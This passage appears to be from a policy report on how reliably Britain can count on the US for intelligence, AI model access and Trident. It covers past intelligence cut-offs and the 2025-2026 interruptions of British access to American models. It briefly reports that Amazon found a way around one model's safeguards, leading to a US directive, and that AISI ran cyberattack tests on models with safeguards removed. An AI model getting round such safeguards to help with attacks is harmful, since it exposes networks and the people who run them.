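| October 2026, Ukraine (disputed) | Warnings of ballistic missiles | Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries | About a week, by Ukraine's account | Warnings resumed, and Washington denied any pause |

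### Britain in 1973 and 1994

Prime Minister Edward Heath took Britain into the European Economic Community in January 1973 and then insisted on consulting his new partners about transatlantic questions. This angered Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, who wanted the European allies to sign a joint declaration with the United States.

In August 1973, Kissinger complained to Nixon by telephone that British officials had briefed the other Europeans without telling Washington beforehand. When he demanded the same briefing, they agreed to give it once but said they had no duty to do so again. He told Nixon he was therefore "cutting them off from intelligence special information they are getting here". The call is included in the U.S. State Department's *Western Europe Regional, 1973–1976*, a collection of declassified papers.

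Kissinger ordered the CIA and other agencies to halt cooperation with their British counterparts, according to Air Mail's *The Real Special Relationship*, a review of Michael Smith's book about the two countries' secret services. The agencies seem to have done less than that, since E-International Relations says only that the flow of intelligence from the NSA and CIA slowed for a time. They may have had their own reasons not to comply fully. Belfer Center's *Forging a Democratic Decision Advantage* says that routine sharing had become a norm and made the two sides dependent on each other.

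Heath retaliated two months later, when war broke out in the Middle East, by restricting American spy flights from British bases. The argument about the flights lasted until the summer of 1974, though the oil crisis meanwhile gave the two governments a reason to cooperate again. Britain could retaliate because Washington needed its bases at the time.

The evidence for a suspension in 1994 is much weaker. The BBC journalist Sheena McDonald claimed that Washington had temporarily cut off Britain's supply of intelligence late that year, causing "panic in Whitehall", and E-International Relations links this to American displeasure at British policy on Bosnia. The claim is plausible because in November 1994 the United States stopped helping to enforce the arms embargo on Bosnia, which Britain still supported. American agencies would then have had a reason to withhold intelligence about arms shipments.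 But one journalist's claim doesn't show how much they withheld.

### New Zealand after 1985

New Zealand's Labour Party won the 1984 election promising to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried them, so in February 1985 the Prime Minister, David Lange, turned away the USS Buchanan, a destroyer capable of carrying them.

Washington cancelled joint exercises with New Zealand and cut off much of the intelligence it shared. In August 1986 it also suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 defence treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. New Zealand stayed in the signals intelligence partnership, and its agency kept working with the other members and opened an interception station at Waihopai in 1989. The United States then gradually restored cooperation, fully in August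 2009 according to a leaked American diplomatic cable.

The cut to New Zealand is the longest known for a Five Eyes member, and it followed a ban on nuclear ships that the country's voters had chosen. American officials worried that other allies would copy the ban, so they had a reason to make an example of New Zealand even though it was small and friendly. New Zealand put the ban into law in 1987 and still has it, which suggests a country can live with a partial cut for decades if its other partners keep working with it. Those partners could share intelligence they had collected themselves, but Britain could not turn to Canada or Australia for a frontier model, because neither makes one.

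### The Binyam Mohamed case

In 2008 Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay and faced trial before an American military commission. He said that interrogators had tortured him into confessing. His lawyers asked the High Court in London to order the British government to hand over documents that could support his account.

The judges found in his favour in August 2008, but left out of their published judgment seven short paragraphs summarising what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment. American officials had warned that publishing the paragraphs could harm intelligence sharing, and David Miliband, the Foreign Secretary, told the court that he took the warning seriously. He relied on the "control principle", under which the country that supplies intelligence decides who else may see it.

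In February 2009 the judges kept the paragraphs secret because of the threat. A year later the Court of Appeal published them, after an American judge in another case had accepted evidence of the same mistreatment. The White House said it was deeply disappointed and that the ruling would complicate the confidentiality of intelligence sharing.

There is no public sign of a formal suspension. But Kenneth Clarke, the justice secretary, said in 2012 that he was sure the Americans had begun to cut back on what they disclosed. Parliament then passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stops courts from ordering the government to disclose sensitive intelligence to help someone with a case elsewhere and lets judges in civil cases consider secret evidence in closed hearings.

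The American threat therefore probably had more effect than the brief suspension of 1973, since it contributed to a lasting change in British law. Ministers also had their own reason to want closed hearings, which would let them defend claims by former detainees without exposing British agencies. They may even have welcomed the threat, as The Observer reported in 2009 that the Foreign Office had asked Washington for one of the letters.

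The same dispute could arise over AI. AISI holds confidential findings about American models, and a British court might order it to disclose some of them, for instance to someone suing a developer. Washington or the developer could then threaten to stop sharing models. An access agreement would need to settle in advance how British courts should treat such material.

### Canada in 2025

In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to Trump, was pushing to remove Canada from Five Eyes. At the time, Trump was threatening Canada with tariffs and saying it should become the 51st American state. Navarro denied the report and said the United States would never jeopardise its national security with an ally like Canada.

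The reported idea of expelling Canada from Five Eyes had no visible result. Canada signed the partnership's warning about frontier AI in June 2026 and attended the ministers' meeting in Sydney that August. The report, if accurate, shows only that an official with no responsibility for intelligence raised the idea and that others did not adopt it. Expulsion would also have been awkward, because the United States relies on Canada to help watch the Arctic.

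### Ukraine in March 2025

Ukraine is not a member of Five Eyes or NATO, but it depended on American intelligence more urgently than any member. It used American information on Russian movements to choose targets and defend its cities. In 2022 this information helped it defeat a Russian airborne operation that might have led to the capture of Kyiv, according to a source quoted in *Trump officials say US paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (Lillis, Sciutto and colleagues, 2025).

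On 28 February 2025 Trump and Zelensky, the Ukrainian President, argued on camera at the White House. The United States then froze weapons deliveries to Ukraine. On 5 March John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing, though officials did not make clear how much of it had stopped. He and Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, suggested that the pause would end once Ukraine moved towards negotiations.

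Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose with a plank and said it had "got their attention", according to CBS News' *Envoy Keith Kellogg compares Ukraine intel sharing pause to "hitting a mule"*. He also linked a way forward to Ukraine signing a minerals agreement, so the pause put pressure on Ukraine in that negotiation too.

Russian missile attacks on two cities killed 15 people in the days after the pause began, according to Kyiv Independent's *US has 'just about' lifted pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025). Better warnings might have saved some of them, but the published accounts are not enough to tell. Zelensky declined to blame the pause for Ukraine's setbacks in Russia's Kursk region. The two governments met in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, where Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire, and sharing had fully resumed by the next day,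 according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy doesn’t believe that intermission in transfer of US intelligence info*.

The pause also restricted Britain. The Financial Times reported that Washington had formally barred allies from passing American intelligence to Ukraine, and the Daily Mail reported that British agencies had received such an order. Officials expected countries with people inside Ukraine to keep passing on some information, but not the time-sensitive information Ukraine needed to hit mobile targets. Britain still had the American material, but Washington could decide how Britain used it. A British copy of an American model would carry a similar risk if the licence let Washington change the permitted uses, for example by forbidding Britain to run the model for a third country.

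Maxar, an American satellite firm, said that the US government had also temporarily suspended Ukrainian accounts on a system through which the firm supplied images. Although the images belonged to a company, they reached Ukraine through an American government programme, so Washington could order the accounts shut. Britain would be in the same position if Washington bought AI access on its behalf.

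### The 2025 order on peace negotiations

In August 2025 American news organisations reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told agencies not to share intelligence about the Russia-Ukraine peace negotiations with any foreign government, including the Five Eyes partners. The order, reportedly dated 20 July, apparently did not stop the United States from giving Ukraine battlefield intelligence. A year later the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, still described the order as an allegation.

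If the reports are right, this is the most relevant of the recent cases for Britain. Washington presumably wanted to negotiate without its allies knowing its position or Russia's, and nobody suggested that it was punishing them. Britain, one of Ukraine's strongest supporters, had its own views on the terms. The UKUSA agreement allows exceptions to the sharing of intercepts only by mutual consent, and there is no public sign that Britain consented.

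An administration could likewise keep sharing most AI models while withholding the one that mattered most in a negotiation or a crisis, even if it had no dispute with Britain.

### Ukraine in October 2026

Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for a worldwide shortage of diesel, and by October 2026 he wanted them to stop. At talks in Miami, his envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner reportedly warned the Ukrainians that he might cut off intelligence if the attacks continued. An American official denied that they had made a direct threat. But UA.News' *The Great Political Game* (2026) reports that Pavlo Palisa, a senior aide to Zelensky, confirmed receiving calls from the administration.

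On the evening of 12 October Russia fired five ballistic missiles at Kyiv before any air raid alert sounded, killing two people. The Ukrainian air force blamed a technical fault on its partners' side. Foreign minister Andriy Sybiha said that intelligence sharing with the United States was continuing.

When asked the next day, Trump said the United States had not stopped sharing intelligence. tv3.lt's *JAV pareigūnas prabilo apie žvalgybos duomenų perdavimą Ukrainai* reports that Mark Rutte, NATO's Secretary General, then said the President had made this very clear. Rutte was repeating Trump's assurance, so his statement adds little independent evidence. The European Commission said it saw no sign of a halt.

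Zelensky disagreed. In an interview broadcast on 18 October, he said Washington had blocked the intelligence and then unblocked it, and that Ukraine had received no ballistic missile warnings on three days (CNA, *Zelenskyy tells NBC 'thankful' US has unblocked intelligence sharing*). "Now it works," he said. The same day, Russia fired 16 ballistic missiles at Kyiv and its surroundings, and he complained that Ukraine had again received no warning.

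Ukrainian officials suspected that Washington was restricting ballistic missile warnings on and off, letting the first wave of missiles through and restoring the warnings before the second, according to *Ukraine suspects US restricting intelligence sharing on Russian Attacks* (Drozdiak, McBride and Krasnolutska). The officials had asked whether the weather or a technical problem was responsible, and had received no answer. A senior Pentagon official said that its policy on sharing had not changed. On 19 October, Reuters' *Rubio denies US paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine* quoted Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, as saying, "There's been no pause." By the next day, Zelensky was saying that the United States had restored the warnings after a week (Euromaidan Press, *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*, 2026).

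It is hard to choose between these accounts. A fault could explain one missed warning, and Ukraine had reason to publicise a cut in the hope of reversing it. But three failures in a week, shortly after a reported threat, make coincidence less likely. Washington could also have slowed the intelligence without adopting a new policy, in which case the Pentagon official's statement would be true but would not rule out a slowdown.

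The American government's role in a similar dispute over satellites was also unclear. Ukraine said SpaceX had limited its forces' satellite communications, so that they could no longer follow drones flying faster than about 100 miles an hour. Zelensky thought the American government had asked for the limit. The administration denied it, while Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said any disruption to the military service, Starshield, would be the government's responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges Ukraine backers to prioritize front-line gear* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, declined to comment on the restrictions in November.

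Missile warnings are much more like an AI service than ordinary intelligence reports are. They are useful for only minutes, only the United States can supply them, and Ukraine cannot stockpile them. An American model could also become slower or less capable without its British customers knowing whether the developer, a fault or the White House was responsible. A promise not to cut Britain off would be hard to enforce if Washington could degrade the service and deny doing so. An access agreement would therefore need minimum service levels and logs that both governments could inspect.

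### What the public cases can prove

Three of the eight cases are well-established suspensions: Britain in 1973, New Zealand after 1985 and Ukraine in March 2025. The United States made threats over Binyam Mohamed that it did not visibly carry out, and it made no official threat against Canada. The other three cases depend on press reports or Ukrainian statements.

Only two of the established cuts affected members of Five Eyes. Ukraine had no comparable agreement and was fighting a war that Trump wanted to end, so its experience is weaker evidence of how Washington would treat Britain. It is better evidence of how Washington treats a partner that badly needs what the United States supplies and has little to withhold in return. Britain is closer to that position on frontier models than on signals intelligence.

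The list also leaves out almost all the sharing that went well. Agencies rarely announce that they have passed on a report, though they have presumably exchanged an enormous number over eighty years. Some exceptions became public in 2025, while Washington was reportedly keeping the peace negotiations from its partners. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Cannot Afford to Lose Intelligence Partners*, the CIA said in July that it had helped Germany foil a Russian plot to kill the head of an arms company, and in August that it had helped Austria disrupt an attack.

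Secrecy can also hide cuts in intelligence sharing. Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to members of Congress after the American attack on Iran in June 2025, and later that year the FBI stopped sharing some intelligence with the national counterterrorism centre for several weeks. The Straits Times' *Little lily pads* (2026) made the first halt public more than a year after it happened. A reduction in what the NSA sends to GCHQ can stay out of the news for just as long. Britain might not notice it either, because an agency cannot easily tell that it is missing a report it never knew about.

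Half of the cases date from 2025 or 2026. Trump's second administration seems readier than its predecessors to use intelligence as leverage, and Kellogg said it had done so with Ukraine. But recent events also get more attention. The 1973 cut is unusually well documented because Kissinger kept transcripts of his telephone calls, which the American government later declassified. Historians may find similar episodes from decades with few known cases.

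### Rare cuts, or cuts when they matter

The record can be read as reassuring. Since 1946 the United States has suspended intelligence sharing with Britain once for certain and perhaps twice, each time partially and temporarily. If every year carried the same risk, two suspensions in eighty years would imply about a 12% chance of one during a five-year AI agreement. Counting the reported order of 2025 as a third would raise that to about 17%.

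Defenders of this view can also point to the many quarrels that led to no known cut in intelligence sharing. In *Transatlantic intelligence ties remain strong*, Kojm (2019) argued that intelligence relationships follow their own logic and that the bitter split over the 2003 invasion of Iraq had only a modest effect on them.

On the other reading, an eighty-year average is the wrong guide because the risk is concentrated in the years when the two governments disagree. Every established cut followed a policy disagreement in which Washington wanted the ally to change course. The risk would be much higher than 12% in a five-year agreement that included a serious dispute, although the public record has too few cases to estimate how much higher. Britain would be most likely to lose access to a model while it was regulating AI in a way Washington opposed or staying out of an American war.

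The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* (2026) argues that intelligence sharing is now less protected from political rows, because Trump has removed many of the career officials who ran it and could keep it going, and has put loyalists in charge of several agencies. The article lists the 2025 pause in sharing with Ukraine and the June 2026 ban on foreigners using two Anthropic models among the causes of European distrust. Both decisions came from the political leadership and took effect at once.

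London and Washington have disagreed far more often than Washington has cut off intelligence, so a dispute does not usually lead to a cut. But in most of the cases where sharing continued, both sides needed the exchange. Britain would mainly receive AI models rather than exchange them, just as Ukraine received American warnings, so the UKUSA record probably makes an AI agreement look safer than it would be.

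### Whether allies are looking elsewhere

The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (September 2026) argued that American partners were seeking more autonomy in intelligence. Sweden's parliament had approved the legal changes for a new foreign intelligence agency, Japan was creating a central intelligence body, and some Australian experts wanted a classified audit of where their country depended on Washington. The article also noted that Britain and Canada had reportedly withheld intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. It argued that the damage from the 2025 pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine outlasted the pause itself, because every partner had seen that Washington could stop and restart sharing as its priorities changed.

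The Atlantic Council's examples suggest unease more than a break with the United States. Sweden was responding to the war in Ukraine, and Japan has long had weak laws against espionage, so both had reasons to reform unrelated to American reliability. Six months earlier, the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) had called the signs of reassessment "not yet a sea change". Just Security similarly notes that the European Commission's plan to combine the intelligence it receives from member states began long before the dispute over the boats.

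Britain may be hedging too. Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has been travelling widely to find new partnerships that would reduce its dependence on American data. She has many possible partners because dozens of countries collect useful intelligence, but Britain does not have that choice in frontier AI.

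## How British access to American AI held up in 2025 and 2026

Britain has relied on American AI for a far shorter time than on American intelligence, but the Trump administration has already interrupted British access. It suspended a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025 and barred all foreigners from two of the best American models in June 2026. By September it was asking developers to keep new models from AISI. British ministers pressed for relief each time, with different results.

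### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed the deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. In the *Memorandum of Understanding* published by the White House, they agreed to cooperate on AI, nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. Their science agencies would run joint AI research programmes and allocate time on public research computers through existing application processes. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for space missions. AISI and its American counterpart would work on standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff.

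Neither government promised to supply the other's companies or public services with models or chips. Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* expected the deal to help Britain keep its access to American frontier laboratories, but that access would have had to come from the companies. The article also argued that Britain had negotiated from relative strength and chosen to become more dependent.

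The memorandum created no legal obligations and committed no money. Either government could leave by written notice, which would take effect after 180 days unless both agreed to another date. A more important condition, in Section III, was that the memorandum would operate only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the wider trade agreement the two countries had outlined that May.

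Washington used that condition within three months. British officials confirmed on 15 December that the United States had suspended the deal the week before, according to Business Recorder's *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025). Peter Kyle, the business secretary, was in Washington for trade talks during the week of the suspension and was celebrating a separate agreement on medicines. On 16 December Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* (2025). The American statement cited Section III, according to Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025).

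American officials objected to Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food standards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025), a republished Reuters report. These complaints had little to do with AI research. The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Just Security noted that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had said the technology deal excluded the tax. It still became part of the dispute because Section III let Washington hold up one agreement over complaints about the other.

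Washington could also argue that it had kept to the memorandum's text. If it had given notice in mid-December, cooperation should have continued until about mid-June 2026. Instead, it claimed that Britain had not met the condition for the memorandum to operate, and this claim required no notice. The two governments had called each other "most trusted security and defense partners" in the preamble, which Britain could not enforce.

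Work on the US-UK tech deal resumed slowly and only in part. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had begun discussing civil nuclear power and a joint fusion summit, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. Reuters could not verify the report. РИА Новости's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of the same article, adds that the parts of the deal on AI and quantum computing were not progressing.

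Then Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries with digital taxes. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported in August that the administration had warned Britain the threat was "not a bluff". The British government said it was willing to discuss the tax, though Politico reported that the government wanted to replace it with a global scheme rather than simply scrap it. In late October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) described talks on the deal as restarted but still stuck on the tax and online safety. No public report suggests that the AI part has resumed.

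American companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure, and have since abandoned some of it. In October Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, unveiled during Trump's visit. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) linked the project's troubles to delays in connecting it to the electricity grid. Britain can therefore lose American computing capacity without any decision by the US government.

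The suspension does not seem to have deprived Britain of any models. British customers kept buying American AI, and AISI received Mythos Preview in April 2026 while the deal was still largely frozen. The clearest loss may have been in research. Britain's memorandum provided for a closer partnership with the US Department of Energy, so Britain might have joined the Genesis Mission before Japan if the AI work had gone ahead, although Japan's funding probably counted in its favour too.

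### The June 2026 directive

The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on Friday 12 June to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, three days earlier. It received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, which was 10:21 p.m. in London.

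Commerce's order restricted access to the models by nationality instead of location, which made it very hard to apply. Blocking connections from abroad would have stopped some permitted users, such as an American in London, and let through many forbidden ones, such as a British engineer in New York or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

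Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted.

According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after Amazon, an Anthropic partner, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also said the method amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but it wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

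AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards alongside American officials before the model launched, but British users lost access to it three days after the launch. This is evidence against the hope that joint testing would make the US government more willing to let British users keep a model.

#### The request for an exemption

By Monday 15 June, Downing Street was lobbying the White House to exempt Britain from the restrictions, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). The Telegraph quoted a source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated they would probably lift the restrictions for everyone or not at all. By 17 June, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) described the answer as a refusal.

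Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, denied through his spokesman that Britain had asked for access. vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026) relays that denial from Politico, along with the New York Post's report that an American official thought exemptions made no sense even for G7 allies. Both accounts may be true if British officials asked informally but never in writing. A government also has reason to deny asking for something it did not get. The reports of a refusal rest on unnamed sources, but Britain certainly received no exemption.

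City AM also reported that the administration had wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether while officials assessed them, and had not meant to target Britain or Europe. If so, exempting allies would have defeated the purpose, and the American refusal was less of a judgement on Britain than it looked. It would also mean that a dispute between the American government and one company was enough to cut off every British customer.

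Starmer was expected to raise the matter at the G7 summit in France, but RUSI says the meeting there between European leaders, Trump and the AI companies did not address the directive. The important talks were between Anthropic and the American government. On 15 June the company's staff met Commerce officials in Washington, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, joined part of the meeting remotely from the summit.

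#### How access came back

The US government first let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a chosen group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). This partial release, in the last week of June, is a better test of alliance status than the blanket ban of 12 June, because officials issued the ban in a hurry but then had two weeks to choose the organisations they trusted. The announced group did not include BT or the British banks, although they also fit Anthropic's description of its members as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

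Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. British users had been without the two models for 19 days. In his letter, Lutnick explained that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to the Financial Times as relayed in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic had built a way to block the technique Amazon found, and CAISI, the American testing centre, supported the fix. The other terms remain largely unknown, a lack of openness criticised in Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn't be opaque*. Britain got the models back because Anthropic satisfied the American government, and there is no sign that British lobbying shortened the wait.

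No public account shows a British body keeping access to either model in the meantime. Narayan, the AI minister, said the most advanced AI in the world "was cut off for everyone in Britain". GCHQ might have kept some access through the NSA, but nobody has reported it. British members of Project Glasswing may have kept the older Mythos Preview, since the order named only the two newer models.

### The hold on AISI

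Before the third interruption became public, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. The Financial Times reported the August order, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations, which excluded AISI. AISI had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the loss of access was limited to one developer at first. A British government source said national security officials feared a new pattern in which AISI would stop getting the best models. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but had no confirmation. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in a letter published that month that Anthropic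 had made clear no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

The suspicion gained support on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had said it was working with the American government to extend Mythos 5.1 to international partners as quickly as possible.

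It is less clear which other models AISI missed. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models, but neither company confirmed this, and British ministers never acknowledged a wider loss of access.

Britain's good relations with the Pentagon did not protect it from the White House, and the timing was awkward for the British government. Trump met Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, at the United Nations on 22 September. The next day Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) gave details of the new defence partnership between the Ministry of Defence's AI taskforce and the Pentagon's chief AI office. The two bodies would develop compatible systems for use in sea lanes and airspace and for protecting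 critical infrastructure.

#### The reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced at the end of September.

The reversal came seventeen days after the first report, but the hold probably lasted longer. The White House must have made the request before Politico reported it, and if the request also explains why AISI didn't have Mythos 5.1, AISI went without that model for several more weeks.

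LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats The Telegraph's account that Narayan's lobbying changed American minds. That is plausible, because he had a specific request and the administration granted it. But the administration's approach to AI safety was shifting anyway. Trump's new AI task force had told developers on 9 October to report security incidents, and a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times treated the reversal as part of a softer stance. The lobbying may have worked because of its timing.

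Neither government has published any terms, and the White House could make the same informal request again. Narayan was allowing for this when he spoke of being "clear-eyed" about permanence. LBC thought Burnham's plans for global AI standards could cause more friction.

#### What AISI could test afterwards

AISI published its next major results on 1 December. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest cyberattack test, Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a company with valuable research to protect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI's staff spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and that the models solved it the first time they used it. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help.

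AISI ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks, a form of access that ordinary customers do not get. This is good evidence that its work with OpenAI continued after the autumn, but it does not show when AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra. It also does not show that Anthropic resumed sharing its strongest models, since AISI said it would test other companies' models later. No public account shows that AISI has ever received Mythos 5.1.

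### Comparing the three interruptions

| | Technology Prosperity Deal | June directive | Hold on AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The administration, as part of trade talks | The Commerce Department | The Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Legal force | None, since the memorandum did not bind either side | Binding on Anthropic | None, but at least Anthropic seems to have complied |
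| What Britain lost | Planned joint research | Two models, for all users | Early testing of some new models |
| How long it lasted | From December 2025, with the AI part apparently still stalled in October 2026 | 19 days | At least 17 days, probably longer |
| Whether alliance status helped | No | No | Probably, through lobbying |
| What restored access | Trade talks, for the nuclear and fusion work only | Anthropic's fix for the safeguards | A change of American policy after British lobbying |

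Each decision came from a different part of the American government, which is another reason for Britain to want an agreement that binds the whole government. How long each interruption lasted had little to do with whether the decision was legally binding. The binding order ended in under three weeks because Anthropic could fix the problem that prompted it, while the voluntary memorandum has been stalled for much longer because Britain would have to change its tax or its online safety law.

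#### How much comfort Britain can take

An optimist can point out that two of the three measures were general. The June directive applied to every foreign national, and the stated purpose of the September request was to test American models at home before sharing them with any partner. Americans also faced limits on both GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models. Both measures ended within weeks, and British users could still use other good models.

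The practical effect was also small. By the estimates discussed earlier, a top closed model stays ahead of freely available ones for about four to eight months, so losing access for 19 days takes up roughly 8 to 16% of that period. Only the suspension of the Technology Prosperity Deal targeted Britain specifically, and it withheld no models.

But a special relationship is most valuable when it exempts an ally from general rules. The AUKUS licence exemption does this, and Tier 1 status briefly did it for chips. In June Britain got the same treatment as every other foreign country. In September a formally general policy mainly affected Britain, because AISI was the foreign body with the most early access to lose.

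British ministers had no right they could invoke in any of the three cases. The June directive overrode every commercial contract, and AISI's access rested on voluntary arrangements with developers. The Technology Prosperity Deal included cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart but did not promise models, and Washington had suspended the deal by the time AISI needed help. British officials could ask for favours, and they appear to have won one of the two they sought over models.

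Washington has also restricted British access to AI models more often than it has cut intelligence sharing. It has cut intelligence sharing with Britain once since 1946, and perhaps twice, but it restricted British access to AI models twice between June and October 2026. The comparison may exaggerate the danger, because officials were dealing with commercial models of this kind for the first time and may settle on a more predictable routine. But they acted because the models were good at hacking, and AISI's December results suggest that the next ones will be better at it.

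## Whether dependence on American intelligence and Trident has constrained British foreign policy

Britain has relied on American intelligence since the 1940s and on American nuclear missiles since the 1960s. Washington has rarely cut off intelligence to Britain, perhaps because British governments have avoided giving it a reason. If so, the known suspensions understate how much dependence has constrained Britain, and an AI agreement could limit British policy even if neither side ever broke it. Britain's past disagreements with Washington are some evidence of how it would behave if it also relied on a guaranteed supply of American AI.

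### What the United States supplies for Trident

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on four Vanguard-class submarines, one of which is always at sea. In 2020, each could carry eight American Trident II D5 missiles and up to 40 warheads, according to NTI's *Nuclear Disarmament United States*. Britain is building the Dreadnought class to replace them.

The arrangement dates from 1962, when the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt, an American missile that Britain had planned to buy for its bombers, and offered submarine-launched Polaris missiles instead. The two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement in 1963 and amended it in 1982 to cover Trident.

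Britain has no stock of Trident missiles apart from those aboard its submarines. It draws on a pool at Kings Bay in Georgia that it shares with the US Navy. The missiles have to return to the United States every few years, and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, services them. Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) says Britain buys the missiles, while the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND, 2026) says it leases them. The difference hardly matters while the pool operates, but it could matter a great deal if Washington closed the pool and the two governments had to decide who owned the missiles.

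Britain also buys American aeroshells, which protect warheads from heat as they fall back through the atmosphere. CND adds that Lockheed Martin developed the navigation system for the Dreadnought submarines. The American company General Dynamics is responsible for the fire-control systems, which prepare the missiles for launch. Successive governments have accepted this dependence because it is cheaper. Eagle (2025), then a defence minister, told Parliament that buying the missile and other non-nuclear parts from the United States significantly reduced the cost of the deterrent.

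The UK government (2026) calls the British warhead "sovereign-designed", but the physicist Norman Dombey says in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience* that it closely follows an American warhead, the W76. Both descriptions can be fair because, according to NTI's *United Kingdom Nuclear Overview*, the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston designs and builds British warheads but starts from the American design.

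Dombey's more interesting complaint is that Britain has to replace its warhead on an American schedule. The US Navy wants a new warhead, the W93, in the mid-2030s, and he thinks Britain will have to follow, although it has no need to replace its own and nobody in Britain helped to choose what the W93 would do. British ministers would dispute this, since they are spending £15 billion on what they call a sovereign warhead programme. If Dombey is right, Britain's nuclear dependence has reduced its control over its own spending, even when the two governments agree on everything else. A country that ran its public services on American AI models would have a similar problem whenever a developer retired one.

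### Firing the missiles and keeping them in service

The Prime Minister can order a Trident launch without American help. In March 2025 Lord Coaker, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the deterrent was "completely operationally independent" (UK Defence Journal, *UK government affirms independence of nuclear deterrent*). The missiles don't need American GPS satellites to find their targets, and American help with maintenance gives the United States no control over deployed missiles (UK Defence Journal, *UK confirms nukes completely operationally independent*).

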